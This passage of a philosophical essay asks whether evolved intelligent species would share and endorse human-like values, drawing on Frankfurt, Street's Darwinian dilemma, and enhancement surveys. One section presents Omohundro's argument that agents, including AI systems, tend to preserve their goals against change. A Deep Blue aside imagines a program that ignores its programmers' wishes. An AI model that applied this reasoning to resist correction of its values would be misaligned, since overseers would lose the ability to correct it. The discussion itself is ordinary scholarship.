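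Grace's comparison with faces doesn't transfer easily to evolution, because an alien species would not have learned its values from examples of ours. Any resemblance would come from similar evolutionary pressures, and where a pressure was missing, the value could be missing too, just as cats lack a taste for sweetness. Other differences would be in degree. An alien might want novelty as we do but take ten years to tire of a game that bores us in a week. Since evolution can produce both missing values and values that differ in degree, neither a face without nostrils nor a slightly wrong face is a safe model for every difference.

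Hanson asked about "rare good values", and their rarity depends partly on this dispute. If small departures from human values ruin a future, only species that match us in fine detail have good values, and such species are probably very rare. If Grace's optimism also holds for evolved species, a broad resemblance may be enough, and good values could be fairly common. Biology alone can't settle the dispute, because the two views differ over what makes a future worth having.

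### What can one case show?

Humans are the only technological species anyone has examined. Let p be the share of intelligent species with values like ours. A uniform prior treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so p starts with an average of 1/2.

Suppose somebody lists what humans value, calls the list "values like ours", and then observes that humans have those values. This observation was certain whether p is 0.9 or one in a billion. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each p by the probability of the observation given that p. Here that probability is always 1, so the estimate stays at 1/2.

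It would be different if somebody had named the target before looking. The chance that a randomly chosen intelligent species matches it is p, so a match favours high values of p over low ones. The uniform prior becomes a density of 2p, and the new average is

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3.

Nobody was there to specify the target before humans evolved. (Whether a moral truth could fix the target instead is a question for metaethics.) A theory can specify part of it without referring to humans. For example, the condition for reciprocity, w > c/b, predicts that animals that keep meeting will often return favours. But the theorists who derived it already knew that humans do this, which may be why they chose to model it, so its success with humans is weaker evidence than a real prediction would be.

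We shouldn't take 1/2 or 2/3 as an estimate of how common human-like values are, because both depend on the prior. If each order of magnitude between one in a million and 1 is equally plausible, as in the calculations about the origin of intelligence, p averages about 7 per cent before we count our own case. Counting it leaves the average unchanged if we defined the target values by looking at ourselves, but raises it to about 50 per cent if someone specified them beforehand.

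The uniform prior can't be right at every level of detail either. It gives p an average of 1/2, but p for a detailed description can't exceed p for a broader one that includes it, so both can average 1/2 only if they are equal. Somebody who starts at 1/2 for "cares about some others" must start lower for "cares about some others and tells jokes", unless they think that every species with the first trait has the second.

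The calculation of 2/3 also assumes that humanity is a random draw from all intelligent species, with each species counting once. But the sample includes only species that ask about their values. Suppose that every species with values like ours asks, but only one in ten of the others does. If the true share p of species with values like ours is 10 per cent, they will make up 53 per cent of the species that ask. With this correction, a match with a target named beforehand would raise the estimate of p from 1/2 to only 0.56. If no other species asked at all, a match would be certain and the estimate would stay at 1/2.

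How serious this is depends on the value. A species that investigates its own origins must have some curiosity, or something with the same function, so our curiosity is almost no evidence of how common curiosity is. Investigating those origins doesn't seem to require a sense of humour, so finding humour in us would have been better evidence than finding curiosity, if somebody had predicted it in advance.

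A second intelligent species would provide a test that our own case can't, because we could list human values before looking at that species. Under the uniform prior, a match would raise the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and a mismatch would lower it to 1/3. We would still have to account for how we found the species, since one we knew about only because it liked to send messages to strangers would be a biased sample.

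## Does a species that has certain values thereby value them?

The commenter who separated the two events in 2009 described the second as one in which a species evolves particular values and then "decides that it likes those values". The quoted phrase can mean that the species cares about what it values, that it approves of its values on reflection, or that it wants its descendants to share them. The last factor in the product, P(L | I and V), is different in each case.

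If liking a value only means caring about its object, the second event has probability 1 by definition. A species that values its children cares about its children, and the same is true of one that values paperclips. Even a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes counts as liking that value, because she does want them.

The word "decides" suggests that the commenter meant more than this, since a decision could have gone the other way. They probably meant reflective endorsement, which is approving of one's own values after thinking about them.

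### The case of hostility to outsiders

Another commenter objected that hostility to outsiders evolved too, as did people's tendency to work hardest when they have someone to fear and hate, and that most people in the discussion would prefer to be rid of both. Evolution doesn't have to make our values consistent, so when people reflect more or their surroundings change, they discover that some of their values conflict.

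A third participant asked whether he would also give up his special care for family, friends and lovers, since that favours insiders too. He answered that people can love their friends without automatically hating strangers, and that hatred makes large-scale cooperation harder. The third participant replied that this practical problem might have other solutions, and that giving up big parts of one's personality for practical benefits can be a real trade-off.

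He agreed with that as a general rule but said it wasn't his reason. He wanted to lose the hatred because it clashed with other values that he had and approved of having, such as rationality and a wider altruism. This is a good answer, because a person whose other values condemn hatred would want to be rid of it even if they found a way round its inconvenience. However, in Choi and Bowles's simulation, hostility to outsiders and generosity within the group evolved together, and nobody knows how far a person could lose one without weakening the other.

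Another commenter was willing to give up much more. He called family a birth lottery and said romantic love could go "right out of the window", as long as he kept affection and intimacy. People with the same evolutionary history can evidently endorse different parts of what they inherited from it.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the structure behind these disagreements in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants a different desire to move him to act. Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order volition, and called a creature with none a "wanton".

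Frankfurt thought that, among animals, only humans appear to evaluate their desires in this way. He also thought that a wanton could reason well about how to get what it wants. If he was right, a species might build a civilisation without asking whether it approved of its motives. It would neither endorse nor reject its values, so on this reading the second event would not happen.

A species that has values but never evaluates them seems unlikely in practice, because long projects require a creature to manage its future wants. A farmer who has to save seed for the spring has a reason to want not to act on his hunger in February. Once he can ask whether he should act on hunger, he can probably ask the same about hatred.

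Second-order desires can conflict. A man may want to be rid of his anger at foreigners and also be proud of it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon noted that Frankfurt took up this problem in his later articles, where he held that having the will one wants depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of these higher-order attitudes rather than others. Endorsement is therefore often a matter of degree.

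Natural selection makes some rejection likely. It favours a motive that increases fitness on average, and two motives that pull in opposite directions can both do so if each tends to win in the right situations. Ten values form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 5 per cent chance of conflicting so badly that the species rejects one of the two, and the pairs are independent, the chance that all ten survive is

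0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10.

These figures are invented, and real conflicts would not be independent, but they show how a species could have only a 10 per cent chance of endorsing all its values and still endorse most of them. On average, about two of the 45 pairs would conflict, so the species would usually keep at least seven or eight of its ten values.

Two commenters disagreed about whether reflection would go further and replace all these values with the purpose that evolution gave them. One, in 2009, compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used to evaluate positions. He argued that a programmer who knew only that the aim was to win could throw those parts away and rebuild them. The other replied that if Deep Blue had found joy and meaning in carrying out the 8,000 parts whether or not it won, it would have had no reason to care what its programmers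 wanted.

The reply seems right. Learning that love of children evolved because it spreads genes gives a parent no reason to stop loving her children, unless she already cares more about spreading genes. A creature has to judge its values by its other values, unless reasoning alone can discover moral truths, which is a question for metaethics.

### Three motives that cannot all survive

A hypothetical species has three evolved motives: loyalty to kin, hostility to outsiders, and a taste for consistent principles, which makes its members uneasy about following a rule they would not want others to follow.

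They begin to examine these motives by asking what would happen if everyone acted on them. "Everyone should look after their own kin" causes little trouble in ordinary times, because a neighbour's devotion to her children doesn't harm mine. But each member of the species is an outsider to somebody, so under the rule "Everyone should attack outsiders," strangers should attack her children. Her loyalty to her children makes that unacceptable to her.

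A member of the species would condemn hostility only if she were loyal to her kin and also cared about consistency. If she were loyal but didn't care about consistency, she could defend her own children and attack other people's without discomfort. If she cared about consistency but not about her kin, she could accept a war of all against all. Any two of these three motives are compatible, but all three together conflict, so one has to give way. If we assume the weakest does, the result depends on how strong each motive was at the start.

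| Kin loyalty | Consistency | Hostility | What the species approves of after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Caring for one's family, under rules that protect everyone's |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Family loyalty and war, with principles that apply only inside the group |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | War as a universal rule, even when one's own family suffers |

The first species resembles the commenter who wanted to lose his hatred, and the third is closer to Niven's Kzinti. All three started with the same motives in different strengths, and none endorses all of those motives. Yet each approves of the values it has kept and would probably regard the other two species as confused or wicked.

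The model is much simpler than real reflection. Few people examine all their motives, and a strong motive can influence the reasoning meant to test it. The second species, for example, might invent a reason why outsiders don't matter, and believe it.

### Gandhi and the pill

Having a value does not entail wanting one's descendants to share it. Someone who loves sweets need not want her grandchildren to love them. However, a well-known argument holds that anyone who has goals normally has a reason to preserve them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about artificial intelligence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Yudkowsky illustrates it with the example of Gandhi.

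Suppose that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he took it, he would kill people and be glad of it. But he has to decide before taking it, and at that point he doesn't want anyone to die. He expects the pill to lead to deaths, so he refuses. In general, an agent with present goals G will keep them if

E[G | keep G] > E[G | change G],

where E[G | …] is how well it expects things to go, judged by G. The satisfaction it would feel under the new goals doesn't appear on either side.

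The same reasoning extends to descendants. If I care what happens to the forests after I die, and my grandchildren will decide that, I have a reason to want them to care about forests. The argument doesn't apply to the lover of sweets, because she wants to eat sweets herself and has no view about how many sweets people eat in the next century. So the third reading follows most easily for values that concern the wider world.

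Omohundro recognised exceptions to his claim that agents will generally try to preserve their goals. An agent might serve its present goals by making itself vengeful, for instance, if its enemies could see the change and would then leave it alone. Human values create a larger exception, because some of them are about values. Gandhi might well have accepted a pill that made him more patient, a parent may want her children to make up their own minds, and a person who thinks she could be wrong about morality may hope that her grandchildren will correct her.

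The argument also depends on the agent having one consistent standard. When a smoker considers a pill that would end her craving, her desire for cigarettes counts against taking it and her desire for health counts in favour. The rule that she should judge the change by her present goals doesn't specify which of those goals to use. Taking the pill would also remove a desire she really has.

In a worse case, there is no stable choice. In the 2009 thread, Wei Dai described a program that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If A, B and C are sets of values that an agent could pass on, then whichever set it is about to pass on, it would choose another instead. Other commenters replied that one could still describe the program as maximising something, by treating "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" as different outcomes. That works, but it lets any behaviour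 count as maximising something, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to preserve its goals.

Even if every member of a species wanted to pass on its values, those values might differ, and members might sacrifice only so much to preserve them. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicted that further evolution will eventually produce descendants who simply and consciously value having more descendants. He expected this to disturb people who care about the distant future. The only way he could see to prevent it was to stop evolution or slow it drastically, under a strong government of the whole civilisation. Hanson thought that such a civilisation would risk slowly rotting and that this was too great a sacrifice. Cultural change could alter descendants' values much sooner than this evolution would.

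### Which traits would people change?

Humans are the only species that can be asked whether they value their own values. According to Reynolds (2020), a 2016 study found that 78 per cent of people wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness, so most people don't approve of themselves in every respect. But wanting to be less shy is different from rejecting a value, and the studies that asked about kindness and honesty are more relevant.

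In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the ranking of all nineteen traits, with reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental and empathy and kindness as the most. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* describes a survey of nineteen traits, apparently the same one, in which people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

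This might mean that people endorse the kindness they have, but there are other explanations. When Hanson discussed the survey on Overcoming Bias, one commenter suggested that saying "I desire to enhance" a trait comes close to saying "I admit a deficit", which is more embarrassing for kindness than for memory. Another had at first imagined a drug that would make him kinder in every encounter, even where he was already kind enough. He thought becoming better at noticing when kindness was needed sounded like a great idea.

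Riis and colleagues' results also suggest that the reluctance was not a settled judgment about the traits. When an advertising line described a drug as enabling the fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait, and their preference for enhancing less fundamental ones disappeared. They seem to have been at least partly protecting their sense of who they were.

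People may also object to the method. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an experiment in which 293 Americans read about a 13-year-old bully whose school offered an empathy programme using either a pill or a video game. Participants disapproved of biomedical methods of improving morals but were open to others, so somebody who refuses a pill meant to make them kinder may still want to be kinder.

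The closest later test of the 2008 findings used a different design. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair with brain stimulation*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) told 894 people about an imaginary brain stimulator with no side effects. About half considered using it on themselves and half on others. Each person rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to use it on the eight most fundamental and the eight least fundamental traits, either to enhance a healthy person or to repair a brain injury.

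Medaglia and colleagues found no overall reluctance to alter fundamental traits, and contrasted this with the earlier work on drugs. But that average combines two opposite effects. They estimated with a statistical model that, on a five-point scale, people were about 0.18 points more willing to alter fundamental traits than peripheral ones in others, and about 0.17 points less willing in themselves. So the reluctance to change oneself did reappear, though it was small. Moral disapproval doesn't explain this reluctance, since participants thought it more morally acceptable to alter fundamental traits than peripheral ones.

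In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people who knew them well did the same for them. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This held after Sun and Goodwin allowed for how much of each trait a person already had, so it can't just be that people believed they were already good enough.

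The acquaintances' answers also suggest that embarrassment isn't the whole explanation, since the acquaintances weren't admitting to a fault of their own. But people's wishes for moral change matched their current traits less closely than their other wishes did. If they had been comparing their conduct with a standard they endorsed, the least honest people should have had the strongest wish to become more honest. In a review, Leach and Iyer (2023) suggest that the desire to see oneself as good and consistent can be stronger than the desire to improve.

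In two later studies, Sun and other psychologists asked 1,818 participants to describe one change that would make them more moral. The most common answer was greater compassion, and participants were most motivated to make changes they thought would be good for their own well-being. Someone who wishes she were more compassionate endorses compassion as a value, even though she is dissatisfied with herself.

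Together, these studies make it fairly likely that most people endorse kindness and honesty, though their reluctance to change is weak evidence of this. The studies provide almost no evidence about the commenter's counterexample, because none of the nineteen traits in the 2008 list was a motive like spite or hatred of foreigners, the kind people seem most likely to reject.

### Testing for attachment to the familiar

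People who don't want to become kinder may have good reasons, or they may prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to investigate which is true, and defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state.

One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers were offered six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

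The reversal test applies to anything that could be higher or lower. Someone who thinks that raising it would be bad overall, and that lowering it would be bad too, needs to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. A quantity that can vary widely has few levels like that, so it would be odd if the present one happened to be among them. If they can't explain it, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

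Bostrom and Ord used the test on intelligence, but it also works for kindness. Suppose a woman would refuse both a pill that made her slightly kinder and one that made her slightly less kind. She might say that very kind people get exploited and very unkind ones have no friends. That is a reason to want to be moderately kind, but it doesn't explain why her present level of kindness is the right one.

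She could reply that evolution has already found the best level. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer for the size of the human heart relative to the body, but it is a poor one for values. Evolution selects for inclusive fitness, not for what makes lives go well, and Bostrom and Ord point out that even a capacity for cruelty may have been adaptive. She might do better to say that the change is risky or that adjusting to it would be disruptive.

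Bostrom and Ord have a second test for objections to the process of changing. In a version about kindness, a poison in the water makes everyone less kind, and a permanent treatment exactly cancels the effect. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become kinder than they ever were unless someone adds more. If the woman wouldn't add more, she doesn't object to people being kinder, so her objection must have been to making the change.

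There is one case in which these tests find nothing to explain. Suppose a person's present level of kindness, k, is also the standard by which she judges every other level, x. Her assessment of x might then be

W(x) = −(x − k)²,

which is highest when x = k, whatever k is. Someone whose kindness is 3 thinks 3 is best, and someone whose kindness is 7 thinks 7 is best. It is no coincidence that each is at her own peak, and neither need be biased. Gandhi is in a similar position when he refuses the pill. The tests are useful when people judge a value by something else they care about, as most people do when they ask whether their kindness helps anyone.

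If liking a value only means caring about its object, a species by definition likes the values it has. If it means endorsing the value on reflection, a reflective species probably likes most of its values but not all, because evolved motives conflict. If it means wanting descendants to keep the value, this holds mainly for values about the wider world, and less reliably where those values conflict or include a wish to improve.

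None of this changes the overall probability very much. If only one species in ten endorsed its whole set of values, the overall probability would fall by a factor of ten, whereas replacing the uniform draw with one that evolution favoured raised the chance of matching twenty details of human values more than 100,000-fold. If human-like values are very unlikely, almost all of that improbability comes from the first event.

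## Is it a coincidence that evolution gave us the values we call good?

Evolution could have given an intelligent species many other sets of values, and it gave us a set that we mostly approve of. Some people think this needs explaining. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, however much suffering comes with it, yet it produced people who think that love and fairness matter and that suffering is bad. If we are right about that, it seems remarkable that such a process led us to these views.

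In his short answer to Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed to *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a dialogue in which he had discussed this about six months before Hanson asked.

### Yudkowsky's moral miracle

The doubter in the dialogue asks how an unloving universe could produce minds capable of love. The other speaker answers that kin selection produced a mother's love for her children, and reciprocity produced friendship between non-relatives. A mother can also love an adopted child, because she isn't calculating her fitness. Some people die for their friends, but devotion persists because people try to tell true friends from fair-weather ones, and someone with many true friends is formidable.

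The doubter's hardest case is Gandhi, who tried to serve everyone, whether or not they served him. The other speaker answers that humans argue about what people should do, drawing on empathy, a sense of fairness and a liking for simple principles, so somebody may conclude that you should never hurt people. The doubter complains that this could explain any behaviour. The complaint is reasonable, since a sketch of how a belief could have arisen is not evidence that it arose that way. But Yudkowsky's main argument requires only that some such causal explanation is true.

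The doubter accepts the causes but still wonders how something as ugly as evolution produced something so beautiful. Evolution lets elephants starve when they run out of teeth, and a creature that felt a single twinge of pity would be kinder than that. The other speaker replies that the question is circular, because evolution produced minds that care about life and happiness, and those minds look back and find it marvellous that it did. These minds imagine that even a "ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with no values at all, would agree with them. The doubter tries to argue for altruism from first principles by saying that it gives life a higher meaning, but this only appeals to another human value.

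In the end the doubter calls the appearance of love a "moral miracle". The other speaker agrees that it was a miracle, but only from the perspective of the morality it produced, and says that nothing surprising happened in terms of cause and effect.

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Ordinary causes, mainly natural selection among social animals that could argue, explain why humans value love, friendship and fairness.
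2. The same causes gave humans the standard by which they judge those values good.
3. Apart from the standards of creatures that value things, no standard makes values good or bad.
4. A match between two things is a coincidence only if nothing connects them.
5. So it is no coincidence that the values evolution gave us are good.

A moral realist can accept every premise except the third. Without that premise, the argument still explains why people approve of their own values (the second event), but it doesn't explain why those values are good, if being good means more than meeting our own standard.

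Yudkowsky gives two reasons for the third premise. The first is that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. This is weak support, because a realist can say that some minds would never see the truth, just as some would never learn from experience. For the second, he suggests that humans like flowers because healthy flowers were a sign of fertile land. If a great light in the sky also declared that flowers were beautiful, its agreement with our taste would be "far too much coincidence". The philosopher Sharon Street had made a detailed version of this second argument two years earlier.

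### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realists as those who believe that at least some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires, feelings of approval, and considered judgments. Anti-realists deny that any such truths exist, but they need not think that whatever a person approves of is good. On one anti-realist view, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that judgment after testing it against everything else he values.

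Yudkowsky is harder to classify. In other posts from the summer of 2008, he held that "right" refers to what humans actually care about, so murder would still be wrong even if a pill made everyone approve of it. Street counts views of this kind as anti-realist. Aliens could likewise use their word "good" to refer to what they care about, and neither species would be mistaken, because they would be talking about different things.

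Street's argument starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that they should look after their children and that they owe something to those who have helped them. Hardly anyone thinks that someone's kindness is a reason to harm them, or that a risk to their own life is a reason to do something. Creatures with these last two views would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection influenced moral judgments indirectly. It acted on unreflective pulls, like the one that makes a bird feed its chicks, and these pulls influenced the judgments people made once they had language.

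If the pulls had been different, the judgments would have been different too. Male lions kill cubs that are not their own and soon mate with the mothers. If humans had evolved like lions, they might see nothing wrong in this. Another of her cases, about "social insects", resembles Darwin's hive-bees but leaves out the killing of brothers. Creatures that evolved like these insects might feel an overwhelming pull to serve the community, and might think their own survival good only so far as they were useful to it.

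Some of the disagreement between those creatures and us might come from different circumstances, just as a rule about sharing water matters more in a desert. But if we disagree about what matters for its own sake, a realist has to say that at least one species is wrong, and we would need a reason to think it is theirs. According to Street, a realist must say either that selection had no relation to moral truth or that it led us towards that truth, and neither answer works.

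### If selection had nothing to do with moral truth

On this option, forming moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Street concludes that most of our moral beliefs would probably be false.

Suppose that there are ten moral questions, each with two possible answers, and that selection settles our opinions without regard to the truth. If either answer to each question is equally likely to be true, and the questions are independent, the chance that we are right about at least eight is

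(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055.

The even odds in this calculation are doubtful, because moral truths were not drawn at random. A realist may think it far more likely that agony is bad than that it is good. If she gives our opinion a 0.9 chance of being true on each question, the chance of at least eight right answers rises to 93 per cent. But she gets the figure of 0.9 from her own moral sense, which selection also shaped.

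A more cautious conclusion is that our moral beliefs are unjustified, whether or not they are true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this by adapting an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

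Somebody who had taken the pill could check their belief by asking a botanist. The closest equivalent for moral beliefs is careful reflection, which has led people to change many of their values. Street replies that reflection can only test some evaluative judgments against others. For example, the 2009 commenter who wanted to lose his hatred of outsiders condemned it by appealing to his altruism. If selection had pushed both motives in directions unrelated to the truth, removing the conflict between them would make his values more consistent but no more likely to be true.

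### If selection tracked moral truth

The alternative to coincidence is that our ancestors did better because they could recognise moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured humans who could respond to reasons, much as it favoured cheetahs that could run fast.

She treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with another, which she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, a moral judgment works like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, linking a situation to a response that helped our ancestors reproduce. Parents who thought they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the thought was true.

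This makes the adaptive link account simpler, since it does not assume independent moral truths. It also explains the benefit more clearly. Recognising a fire or a predator helps an animal avoid being burned or bitten. Moral truths, as many realists conceive of them, cannot injure an animal, so a realist has to explain what our ancestors gained by detecting them.

Street also thinks the tracking hypothesis explains less of what people believe than the adaptive link account does. An evolved preference for relatives and likely allies would explain why people readily think outsiders deserve worse treatment, but a realist who thinks this belief is false can't say people hold it because it is true. The tracking hypothesis also doesn't help explain why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. A realist can say this judgment is false. On the adaptive link account, it never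 became common because it would have been useless.

The comparison seems to favour Street for basic concerns like survival and children, but some philosophers still defend tracking. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to tracking all fail, so a realist could accept this side of the dilemma. Another defence identifies goodness with something natural that animals can evolve to detect, such as health or successful cooperation. Street replies that we would have to use our evaluative judgments to establish which natural property goodness is, and the social insects, using theirs, might choose a different one. If only one species would be right, the realist still has to explain why selection would have led us to the right property.

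A realist might say instead that moral knowledge is a by-product of general intelligence, just as humans can do astrophysics even though selection never favoured that ability. Street answers that an ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be very specialised, and so would be as unlikely to appear by accident as a fully developed eye. Her answer is less convincing if people reach moral truths through ordinary reasoning rather than a special moral sense.

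Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whose work Dale and Saad cite, argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. Selection would probably favour concern for oneself and one's relatives, so concern for all may owe more to reason. But Yudkowsky's explanation of Gandhi is a rival to this one. If empathy and a liking for simple principles can lead people to the rule that nobody should hurt anyone, their reaching it doesn't show that they discovered an independent truth.

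*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. Street says her argument depends on the biology being roughly as she describes. She adds that the same dilemma would arise for any other cause that had a large enough influence on our values and worked without reference to moral truth. If culture were the main influence on our values, for example, a realist would have to explain why it led us towards the truth.

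Anti-realists can easily explain why the values evolution gave us match what is good. They think our attitudes determine what is good, much as people's attitudes determine the rules of table manners, so it is no coincidence that our beliefs about either tend to be right. On Street's version of this view, selection led us to think that breaking our bones is bad, and it is bad because this judgment survives when we test it against the rest of what we value.

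### A third factor

Several moral realists have looked for something that could connect evolved beliefs with moral truths without either affecting the other. Two thermometers in the same room show the same temperature in this way, because the air warms both. If these realists succeed, our moral beliefs could match the truth even if natural selection did not favor them for being true.

David Enoch explains the match between our evolved values and what is good by assuming that survival is generally good. Ancestors who valued survival were more likely to survive and reproduce, so selection pushed them towards a true belief. Erik Wielenberg argues that the mental abilities a creature needs to think that it has rights also give it those rights. If so, evolution gave us both the belief that we have rights and the rights themselves when it gave us these abilities.

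Skarsaune's version, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, uses pleasure and pain. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food or their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more offspring. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then selection both made these things good, by making them pleasant, and led us to believe they were good. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase he borrows from Enoch.

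Skarsaune replies that if pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad, then many or most of our evaluative beliefs would be false anyway. We would be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that army cooks have a reason to make the food tasty. A theory that implies massive error in that case would be correct on that point, so the implication is no objection to the theory.

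The harmony covers only part of what people value. Skarsaune accepts that selection may also have given us tendencies to repay favours, admire altruism and treat outsiders worse, but he thinks these influence our beliefs less strongly. Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, and Nietzsche rejected admiring altruism. These examples show that people can resist such tendencies, but not that the tendencies are weak. The near-unanimous approval of cooperation in Curry's 60 societies suggests they are not.

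The harmony would not be unique to human values, either. If a species of social insects enjoyed serving the hive, serving it would usually be good for them, and they would be right to think so. The Kzinti would likewise be right about the pleasure they take in duels. On this account, almost any species capable of pleasure would be right about its own pleasures. Being right about them doesn't settle whether anyone may kill a brother for the hive's sake, or whether a stranger's pain should matter to us, and species seem most likely to differ on those questions.

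Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the person feeling it dislikes it. If dislike isn't required, a drug could make a patient enjoy the pain of his broken leg, and it is hard to believe that the sensation would still be bad for him. If dislike is required, pain is bad partly because of the sufferer's attitude, so realism, as she defines it, fails for pain.

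Skarsaune answers that Street fails to distinguish between disliking a sensation, wanting it to stop, judging that there is a reason to stop it and judging that it is bad. An animal without concepts can do the first two. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel seem to have meant that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about its badness, not that it would be bad even if no one disliked it or wanted it to stop. So Street's argument about pain succeeds against realism as she defines it, but probably not against the realism they defend.

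### Using a moral belief to defend moral beliefs

Each third-factor account assumes that survival is good, that certain abilities give a creature rights, or that pleasure is good. These moral claims are among the beliefs whose reliability was in question. Street later compared a realist who argues this way to someone who insists that she has won the New York lottery when she knows only that she entered.

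Parfit thought she was asking for the impossible. He imagined a despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. They would fail, but their failure would not show that the clock was wrong. Similarly, nobody can show that selection gave us true moral beliefs without assuming something about which moral beliefs are true.

The same difficulty arises for perception, because we can't check our senses without using them. Someone who tests her eyesight by touching what she sees, or with an optician's instruments, is still relying on her senses. Biologists explain that good eyesight helped animals avoid predators, but they learned about predators by looking. If we can't legitimately use a faculty to defend its own reliability, we should doubt both that cruelty is wrong and that trees exist.

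Street answers that the explanations differ. Biologists have to mention predators to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that a predator was nearby. To explain why it helped them to believe that they should feed their children, biologists have to mention feeding and children, but not whether the belief is true.

Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, thinks that Street makes two arguments that need separate replies. In one, she asks what could connect evolution with moral truth. Berker replies by distinguishing what causes something from what it holds in virtue of. Suppose that selection caused us to dislike burns, and that burns are bad in virtue of being painful. Together, these facts explain why our belief that burns are bad is true. A realist can use both relations because Street does too, when she says that selection caused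 our attitudes and that moral truths hold in virtue of those attitudes.

Berker reads Street's other argument as the old problem of how to justify our most basic ways of thinking without relying on them. He says that evolution adds little to this problem and that anti-realism does not solve it. In reply to a related objection, Street had argued that aliens with completely different values could become anti-realists for the same reasons she did, so her argument doesn't depend on human values. But those aliens would still need to trust their reasoning.

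The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street's dilemma. If the dilemma refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief. What the evidence supports would then depend on our attitudes, which few people want to accept. Street accepts that the dilemma can probably be extended to reasons for belief, so she doesn't think the response refutes her view, even if its conclusion is unwelcome to others.

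Dale and Saad note another possible reply, that when an argument would overturn a very large share of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up the beliefs. This reply helps someone who is more confident that torture is wrong than she is in any premise about evolution and knowledge. But it doesn't explain what connects her confidence to an independent truth.

The comparison with perception gives realists some protection, but perception and values differ in a way that favours Street. An octopus and a diver steer around the same rock, although their eyes evolved separately. If Darwin's bees could reason, they might agree with us about the rock but disagree about whether a sister should kill her brothers. The bees could also build a third-factor account as consistent as ours. They might say that the good of the hive is what matters and that selection made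 them value it, so their values are broadly correct.

A realist can therefore explain the match between our evolved values and moral truth if she may assume some moral truth. That assumption could be true even if she couldn't prove it to a bee. But the explanation gives us no independent reason to think that we are right rather than the bees.

### Would a designer explain the match?

A theist can say that the match was intended. If God is good and wanted creatures who could tell good from bad, God could have arranged for evolution to produce them. The philosopher John Hare takes up Street's dilemma from a theistic point of view in *God's Command*. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 8.3.3, “Sharon Street”* explains that realism faces a difficulty because we come to see the processes behind our moral beliefs as unlikely to be reliable. That would not be so if someone who knew the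 moral truth had set up those processes to be reliable.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the answering speaker asks whether the doubter believes that a "shadowy figure" directed evolution and, if so, how this figure came to prefer love, friendship and fairness. Evolutionary psychology can explain how humans came to have these preferences, but a designer who already had them would need an explanation too. The speaker concludes that the designer must also have evolved, so there was no point in introducing it.

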